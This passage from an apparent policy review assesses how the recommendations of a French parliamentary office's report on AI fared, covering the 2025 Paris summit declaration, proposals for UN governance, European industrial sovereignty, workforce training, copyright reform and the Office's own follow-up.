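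The signatories devote one short paragraph to safety. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They do not ask whether the companies kept them, although the safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit. The only specific danger they mention in the paragraph is to the integrity of information. They do not refer to the full scientific report that Bengio's group had published for the summit in January 2025. Salmon had worried that a broader agenda would draw attention away from the risks, and this paragraph comes close to what he feared. The governments that negotiated it are responsible for this, not the rapporteurs.

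The Élysée lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, which organises sustainability events, counted 61 countries, so a few may have signed later. Business Standard reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain therefore wanted more about serious risks, while the United States was already further from a risk-based approach than the rapporteurs were.

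Signing the text committed governments to very little, and EU member states treated it as a non-binding instrument. They had approved it by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

Safety researchers and some developers were disappointed. Bengio said the summit had missed the chance to deal realistically with the risks of the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency because the technology was advancing so fast. Amodei's company sells such models and gains from being seen as careful, but Bengio has no such commercial motive, and the declaration supports his complaint because its signatories agreed on no new test, threshold or duty for the developers of those models.

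### One world organisation and one framework

The rapporteurs counted competing projects for world governance of AI, including those of the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and China. In recommendation 2 they choose the UN because they consider it the only organisation fully legitimate for all countries. A new specialised UN agency would have tasks ranging from coordinating regulation to narrowing the digital divide between rich and poor countries.

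Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, are separate bodies with their own founding treaties, members and budgets, so creating one takes long negotiations and ratification by many states. The rapporteurs support the idea by citing a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The paper, however, outlines four different bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set and monitor standards, one to spread access, and one to do safety research. Combining several of these jobs in one agency would reduce the overlap that bothers the rapporteurs, but it would also give every government more to object to.

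Piednoir asked at the adoption meeting whether the idea was realistic, how long it would take and what form it would have. Chaize answered only that the rapporteurs hoped to use the summit to make progress on the subject. Narassiguin expected no binding framework soon but said that non-binding standards can still improve practice around the world, and her more modest hope has proved more accurate.

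The signatories in Paris repeated their support for an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both part of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted in September 2024. They did not propose an agency, but they promised to make existing efforts complement each other and avoid duplication, a mild version of the streamlining the rapporteurs wanted.

The UN General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence without prescribing policy. The dialogue brings governments and other participants together once a year, with its first two meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or inspect a company. The rapporteurs had presented their agency as the logical next step after these two bodies, but that step looks difficult. In September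 2025 an American official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI.

CeSIA proposes a narrower approach, international "red lines" on AI. It helped launch an appeal for them, which twelve Nobel laureates signed and supporters presented at the UN in September 2025. At the OPECST hearing, Grimonpont asked for a binding agreement, inspired by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, to ban capabilities and uses that endanger other countries. Governments could more easily agree on a few prohibitions than on an agency responsible for everything from safety to the digital divide. The United States and China would still have to take part, and someone would have to check compliance.

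Recommendation 3 concerns what a world framework would regulate. The rapporteurs borrow a method from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, which separately examines the context in which people use a system, the data that go into it, the model itself and the tasks it performs. For an AI tool that reads X-rays, rules could then cover the hospital's procedures, the patients' images, the model's design and the diagnosis it suggests. The method helps regulators see where a problem starts, but it doesn't settle how strict they should be at each point, which governments disagree about.

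It also fits poorly with recommendation 2. The rapporteurs choose the UN because it represents everyone, but would start from the work of two organisations to which most countries do not belong. In the Paris declaration, the signatories acknowledged the work of the OECD and the EU, alongside that of UNESCO, the African Union and others, but did not begin a common regulatory framework.

### A European programme and a role for parliament

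The rapporteurs complain that French governments had considered a large European AI programme since 2017 without producing one. In recommendation 4, they propose that France and four partners begin without waiting for all 27 EU members. They believe the five have similar views on AI at work and on help for small companies. The programme would go beyond funding innovation and applying the AI Act by promoting uses of AI that respect human rights, so that commercial, security and oppressive uses would not be the only ones.

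The rapporteurs disagreed on the form such cooperation should take. At the adoption meeting, Sabatou cited Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as proof that these countries can succeed together. Narassiguin thought AI was changing too fast for an "Airbus of AI" and preferred a network of companies and public laboratories, from chip design to applications. Recommendation 4 does not specify either model, though a single industrial champion and a network need different budgets and management.

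The Paris summit brought announcements of large investments in Europe, but no five-country programme. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, most of it private. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The summit's new partnership for AI in the public interest had nine founding countries, including Kenya, India and Chile, but only France and Germany were among those the rapporteurs had named.

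A closer match came up at the April 2026 hearing, where Grimonpont mentioned an initiative for frontier AI (the most advanced models) supported by France, Germany and the Commission. He wanted its funding to depend on the development of safe and reliable systems, which fits the ethical programme the rapporteurs had described.

The last of the five recommendations was the cheapest and easiest to carry out. The rapporteurs asked for a deputy and a senator on the summit's steering committee, to give the event more democratic legitimacy, and said that the Office was ready to help. The request came late. By the end of November 2024 the government had settled the themes and the governance group had been at work for months, so two members of parliament could have influenced the final negotiations but hardly the agenda.

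Days before the summit opened, the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale discussed the event's five themes and the government's hopes for concrete progress. This was ordinary scrutiny of foreign policy, which the committee could have carried out without recommendation 5, and it gave neither chamber a role in organising the summit.

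## The national recommendations, reactions to them and what followed

The argument over an "Airbus of AI" was part of a wider disagreement about recommendation 6, which calls for an independent French or European industry along the whole AI value chain. All three rapporteurs thought France relied too heavily on American suppliers, but they disagreed on whether French or European companies should replace them and on how much of the chain those companies could cover.

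### A French industry or a European one

The title of recommendation 6 includes both "French" and "European", but the explanation favours France. Sabatou and colleagues write that the country should build the links of the chain itself and turn to European partners where it cannot control everything alone. Sabatou argued much the same at the adoption meeting. According to the OPECST minutes, he said that France was not a small country, had invented its own high-speed train, the TGV, and had been among the first to build high-quality nuclear plants. He added that if France were starting on nuclear power in 2024, people would say it could not manage alone.

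These precedents are of limited help because state-owned companies bought the trains and the reactors, which gave the manufacturers a guaranteed customer. An AI developer has to win over users who can switch to an American product in minutes. The nearest equivalent to that guaranteed customer in recommendation 6 is public procurement, an idea the rapporteurs take from McKinsey, with defence and health as examples.

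Narassiguin preferred the Dutch approach. She said the Dutch had realised they lacked the resources to compete with OpenAI or Nvidia and had chosen niches where they could compete. She wanted sovereignty on a European scale, with France as strong as possible within it. The niches she suggested for France included data storage, processors that use less electricity, and small specialised systems for fields such as health. Senator Salmon also thought Europe was the right scale and said the rapporteurs clearly differed on this.

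A niche brings bargaining power, but not the independence proposed in recommendation 6. Chipmakers around the world need ASML's machines, yet Dutch companies depend on Nvidia's processors and American cloud services. The recommendation therefore leaves open a second disagreement, about whether to cover the whole chain or only chosen parts of it, which the phrase "French or European" does not settle.

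The rapporteurs also drew different lessons from individual companies. Piednoir asked about the "disaster" at Atos, a French IT group that had nearly collapsed under its debts and that he described as a former leader in data storage. Narassiguin concluded that France should build networks of companies and laboratories so that it never depends on a single firm. Chaize said that everyone could be shocked by what had happened, but his only remedy was to work for sovereignty. In July 2025 the state agreed to buy Atos's supercomputer business, which protected that part of the supply chain.

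Sabatou was more worried about Mistral AI. He considered it the best option for requests in French, but feared that foreign investors were taking a larger share of the company with each funding round and might end up controlling it. He wanted a sovereign fund for new technologies, which could draw on household savings in the same way as the Livret A, a popular state-regulated savings account. The fund is not among the 18 recommendations. Narassiguin also supported Mistral, but noted that it had slipped in international rankings and did not want policy to focus on one company.

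Mistral's ownership was still a concern in July 2026, when Antoine Valentin stated in a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, that the company's main investors are not European. Valentin is a deputy of the Union des droites pour la République, a party allied with Sabatou's. His statement leaves out the Dutch company ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. Sabatou might still consider a Dutch shareholder foreign, but for Narassiguin such an investment is roughly how European sovereignty should work.

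By late 2026 France did not have the independent industry described in recommendation 6. An Assemblée nationale inquiry into digital dependence heard auditors from the Cour des comptes, who had concluded in October 2025 that France was struggling to achieve its goal of digital sovereignty. They had studied the state's civilian computer systems, over which the government has more control than over the market.

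The cooperation that did take place was mostly European and fairly modest. Inria (2026) describes Franco-German workshops in which more than 100 company representatives met suppliers and academics to discuss uses of AI in energy, health, manufacturing, food, media and telecommunications. The results were presented to both countries' industry ministries. This is closer to Narassiguin's network than to Sabatou's national industry, though the workshops dealt with applications, not chips or cloud services.

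The Office returned to the question at its hearing of 2 April 2026. According to the OPECST minutes, Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA said that the four largest American AI companies planned to invest $650 billion in infrastructure that year. That is about twenty times the €27 billion that the French AI Commission had wanted to spend over five years. The rapporteurs had never proposed to match such sums, and with their slogan about a good AI at home they accepted second place. But a good French AI protects the country only if French companies and administrations use it, and Alexis Bacot, of the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, pointed out that users will leave a domestic product that lags behind for a more competitive one.

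Françoise Soulié, of the industry association Hub France IA, thought dependence was a more useful idea than sovereignty. She said large companies had begun to work out which of their systems would stop working if someone in the White House cut off access. The state could set priorities the same way, starting with the systems whose loss would do the most damage, but Recommendation 6 contains no such ranking.

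### What researchers said about the report

Reactions to the report as a whole are hard to find with a general web search, though companies, rights holders or newspapers may well have commented. On 9 December 2024, Sorbonne University's AI centre (SCAI) posted *Parliamentary report* (2024), an English version of the introduction to the summary, without adding any assessment. The most direct comments came from two researchers who spoke to the people who wrote the report at the April 2026 hearing.

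Jean Ponce, a computer vision specialist at the École normale supérieure and New York University, called the summary very well done. But he said its claim that industry dominated AI research was false, at least in computer vision and robotics, the fields he knew best. He accepted that academic laboratories found it harder to work on large language models, which need enormous computing power.

The rapporteurs' evidence fits Ponce's narrower claim better than their own. Their comparison of the Jean Zay supercomputer with xAI's far larger installation shows that a public laboratory cannot train the biggest models, but not who has the best ideas in robotics. In recommendation 14 they state that private research is well ahead, without distinguishing between fields.

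Ponce then argued that only public research could supply the next inventions, because industry exists to make money and does not do long-term research. His own examples weaken this argument, because the two inventions he credited for the success of deep learning both came from company laboratories. Yann LeCun and colleagues developed convolutional networks at AT&T, and transformers came from Google.

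Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria said that the report was right to stress the risk of technological dependence. He proposed looking for methods that need less data and computing, and cited an Inria robotics team whose algorithms might run on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, at a hundredth of the cost. When Sabatou asked whether talk of "frugal" AI was an excuse for Europe's low investment, all the researchers said no. But Laurent Simon, the Bordeaux computer scientist, conceded that the first stage of training a language model cannot be frugal, because the model needs as many examples of human text as possible. Frugal methods could therefore reduce French dependence sooner in robotics than in chatbots.

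Gerbeau also said that French academic research was still competitive. In computer graphics, an Inria team had invented Gaussian splatting, a way of drawing three-dimensional scenes, which had displaced a Google method. In weather forecasting, another team with far fewer resources than Google and Huawei had matched their models. He named DINOv2, an image-recognition model, as a product of French academic research, although Meta developed and released it, with Inria researchers among its authors. The model is a better example of collaboration between public and private laboratories, which the rapporteurs had admired in the Netherlands, where researchers can spend three to five years in a company and then return to a university.

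The rapporteurs treated the loss of researchers abroad as urgent, and wrote that France was not a training centre for Silicon Valley's future geniuses. Gerbeau said that departures had peaked around 2018 and had recently begun to reverse. He gave no figures, and he helps to run an institute that competes for these researchers, so his account is encouraging but not conclusive. He also acknowledged that the gap in resources between universities and the technology giants remained enormous.

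Both men work in publicly funded research and would benefit from more funding. But if their correction is right and French laboratories already lead in some fields, recommendation 14 should aim to support those strengths as well as to catch up.

### Who leads the strategy and who counts the money

The government took an early step towards recommendations 7 and 8, which call for a real public policy with objectives, resources and monitoring, steered at the highest level. An interministerial committee met on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. Its dossier, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, 2025), has a preface by the prime minister and announces a new impetus for the national strategy. The dossier presents France as a champion of AI thanks to the 2018 strategy, which the rapporteurs had described as having no leader.

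The national audit court gave a more mixed verdict nine months later. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) praises French progress in research and generative AI and ranks the country third in the world for AI research and training. It also notes that France rose from 13th to 5th in one year in the Global AI Index, an international ranking. Research policy takes longer than a year to produce results, so the OPECST report cannot have contributed much to this rise.

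The auditors' figures support the complaint behind recommendation 7. The interministerial committee counted more than €2.5 billion invested since 2018. The auditors put the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, at €1.3 billion, and the sum planned for the second, from 2023 to 2025, at €1.1 billion, a third less than the government had first announced. By 30 June 2025, ministries had used only 35% of the second-phase money. The amount actually spent was therefore about:

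€1.3 billion + (0.35 × €1.1 billion) ≈ €1.7 billion

The committee may have included other programmes or money that ministries had promised but not yet paid. Still, a gap of about €0.8 billion makes it hard for parliament to know what the policy costs. The auditors also found that the government had started the second phase without evaluating the first. In a July 2026 question, Valentin asked for an account of each target, including the aim of winning 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI (AI that runs inside devices) by 2025. The government has partly carried out Recommendation 7, since it has objectives and money, but monitoring remains weak.

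Recommendation 8 has fared worse. In November 2025, the auditors found that the strategy's governance was still complex. According to Valentin, the post of national coordinator was vacant from July 2025 to March 2026. He cites the audit court as his source, but its November report could not have recorded an appointment made the following March, so the dates rest on his statement. If they are right, the post was vacant for eight months, longer than either of the two vacancies the rapporteurs had criticised.

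The prime minister's committee partly meets the recommendation, but it is unclear whether the new coordinator reports to the prime minister, as the rapporteurs wanted. Reporting to the prime minister would give the coordinator more authority over ministries, but it would not prevent another vacancy. The simplest remedy for a vacancy is a deputy who takes over automatically.

### Training and use at work

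The government's main commitment on recommendation 9, AI training for everyone, predates the report. In May 2024 Macron announced €400 million for nine centres of excellence, to raise the number of people trained in AI from 40,000 to 100,000 a year. The nine centres now exist and are attached to large universities.

France has partly carried out the recommendation, mostly at the top of the education system, but has done much less for non-specialists. The Cour des comptes concluded that the country was still behind in adapting ordinary education and continuing training, and that the government had yet to design essential work for schools and universities. In July 2026 an Assembly committee reached a similar view on teachers. *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026) found that gaps in their training slow the use of AI in class, although initial training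 has begun to cover the subject. An Ipsos survey of December 2025, which a small-business association cited at the OPECST hearing, found that 21% of employees had received AI training. The share was 30% in large groups and 16% in small firms.

Grimonpont objected to relying on training at all. He said technology companies like AI literacy because it popularises their products and shifts responsibility for harm from the developer to the user. He thought it far harder to teach 70 million people to use a technology they don't understand than to regulate it. This is a fair warning about harms such as faked sexual images, which training the victims would not prevent. It applies less to a teacher deciding when pupils may use a chatbot. Narassiguin had raised that problem in 2024, when she said AI could hold pupils back if they relied on it too early.

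In July 2025, the government launched a plan for companies called *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"). In its text, the government describes the plan as the last building block of Macron's 2018 strategy. The plan includes local AI "ambassadors" to show firms what the technology could do for them. It partly answers recommendation 10, on helping people adopt AI at work, and resembles the regional centres that the rapporteurs proposed in recommendation 12. But the Dutch coalition they had taken as a model goes beyond advising businesses, bringing employers, universities and research centres together in seven regional centres and 18 working groups.

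Use of AI is growing quickly in any case. Bacot told the hearing that 26% of small and medium-sized companies used it in 2025, twice the share of a year earlier. He also mentioned "Je choisis la French Tech", a scheme that aims to bring large companies' purchases from start-ups to €1 billion a year by 2030. The rapporteurs had wanted to abandon French Tech altogether. Soulié said that start-ups were easy to create in France but struggled to sell to the state and large companies, which suggests that the rapporteurs were wrong to dismiss this kind of help.

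Her evidence does support recommendation 11, on social dialogue, especially its less noticed call for discussions within companies between employees, IT managers and personnel departments. The rapporteurs wanted these in addition to a national negotiation. Soulié said that AI projects fail when managers start them without asking what the staff need. Employees without suitable tools from their employer often turn to unauthorised ones, which can expose confidential data.

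### Trustworthy AI and other kinds of research

In recommendation 13, the rapporteurs asked the economy ministry to renew the Confiance.ai programme or quickly set up an equivalent that combined technology, evaluation and standards. It is unclear whether the ministry has done so. The closest equivalent that witnesses described at the hearing is Inesia, a new national institute for evaluating AI safety. It brings together Inria, the national cybersecurity agency, the national testing laboratory and a state centre for digital regulation. Inesia covers evaluation, but Confiance.ai had also brought in industrial companies to build tools for their own factories and vehicles.

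The need for such tools remains. Gerbeau said that people had talked about trustworthy AI for years but had made little progress on guarantees for statistical systems, which include language models. The Cour des comptes, however, reported significant progress on trust between 2023 and 2025. Confiance.ai was running for much of that time, so the finding is not evidence that it has a successor.

Recommendation 14 suggests combining language models with symbolic AI, and Simon described one way to do it. The language model translates a user's question from ordinary language into a formal description, which the user checks. A program based on logical rules then derives an answer that is certain to follow from that description, and the language model translates the answer back into ordinary language. For a question about drugs that should not be taken together, the program would consult a map that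 links two drugs only if scientific publications have confirmed that they interact.

The method keeps the language model away from the step where invented facts do most harm, but it works only for questions that people can state precisely. The philosopher Daniel Andler was sceptical, saying Simon was pursuing the old dream of symbolic AI, which had failed some fifty years earlier because nobody could describe the world in formal terms. Simon accepted that this was true of the world as a whole, but defended the method for narrow scientific questions. Neither could say in advance how much the approach could achieve, which supports the rapporteurs' request for variety in research.

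### French-language data and copyright

Recommendation 16, on French-language datasets, would let developers train models on French cultural archives. This is in tension with recommendation 17, a copyright reform that would protect the people whose work those archives hold. The national audiovisual institute's archives, for example, contain performances, scripts and music that belong to others, so the state cannot simply give them to Mistral.

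The rapporteurs took the idea of datasets from Spain, which has run a national plan for the "new economy of language" since 2022 and funds collections of text in Catalan, Basque and Galician as well as Spanish. Sabatou also thought that carefully checked archives could serve as reference data free of the errors that models pick up from the internet. In late 2025 the auditors still listed data access, quality and sovereign storage among five critical challenges that French policy had not addressed well enough.

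Copyright has received far more attention. The rapporteurs wanted a reform to settle the balance between rights holders and AI companies and to clarify the legal status of works made with AI, but they did not choose a solution. They also mentioned "machine unlearning", a technique that alters a model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. A court could order this instead of making a company retrain the whole model. But someone would need to verify that the unlearning had worked, and the rapporteurs did not say how.

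In July 2025 the Sénat's culture committee published a report on AI and creative work that raised the prospect of a new law and a tax on AI companies. Four members of the Office, including Piednoir, sit on that committee. In December 2025 senators introduced a bill to create a presumption that AI companies have used cultural works. Piednoir told the April 2026 hearing that the committee had discussed copyright and model training the day before.

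A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books would struggle to prove it, because she has no access to the training data. Under a presumption of use, the developer would have to show that it had not used her books. Chudeau and Calvez support the idea and call it legally workable. They consider the current European system unsatisfactory because it lets developers copy works for data analysis unless the owner objects, and owners cannot tell whether developers respect their objections.

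Chudeau and Calvez also propose that AI providers pay a flat-rate contribution to support the cultural sector. Companies that behaved well would pay less, and the contribution would not replace licensing agreements. It would be simpler to collect than payments for each work, but the money might not go to the authors whose works the developers had used. The neighbouring rights that the OPECST rapporteurs wanted to discuss would tie payment more closely to particular rights holders. Chudeau and Calvez would also refuse copyright to works generated entirely by AI.

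Recommendation 17 was only to prepare a reform, and parliament has clearly been preparing one, so the recommendation has been at least partly carried out. The OPECST report was one of several sources of pressure for reform. It referred readers to an earlier Assembly study, *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Pradal and Rambaud, 2024), for 33 more detailed proposals.

### Monitoring by the Office

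The last of those 33 proposals was to give OPECST permanent oversight of AI questions, and the rapporteurs adopted much the same idea in recommendation 18. The Office could begin this work without anyone's permission. At its April 2026 hearing, about sixteen months after the report, Narassiguin and Sabatou returned to question researchers, business associations and a ministry official about recent progress and how companies were using AI.

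This was partial follow-up, because the Office updated its knowledge of the technology but did not go through the 18 recommendations or ask the official which of them the government had accepted. The Cour des comptes checked budgets, vacancies and missed targets in detail, and Valentin cited its report, not the Office's, when he questioned the minister. The Cour has the staff and legal powers to examine ministries' accounts. The Office could use its scientific advisers and its members from both chambers to test whether the government is funding the right kinds of research, which no one can judge from accounts alone.
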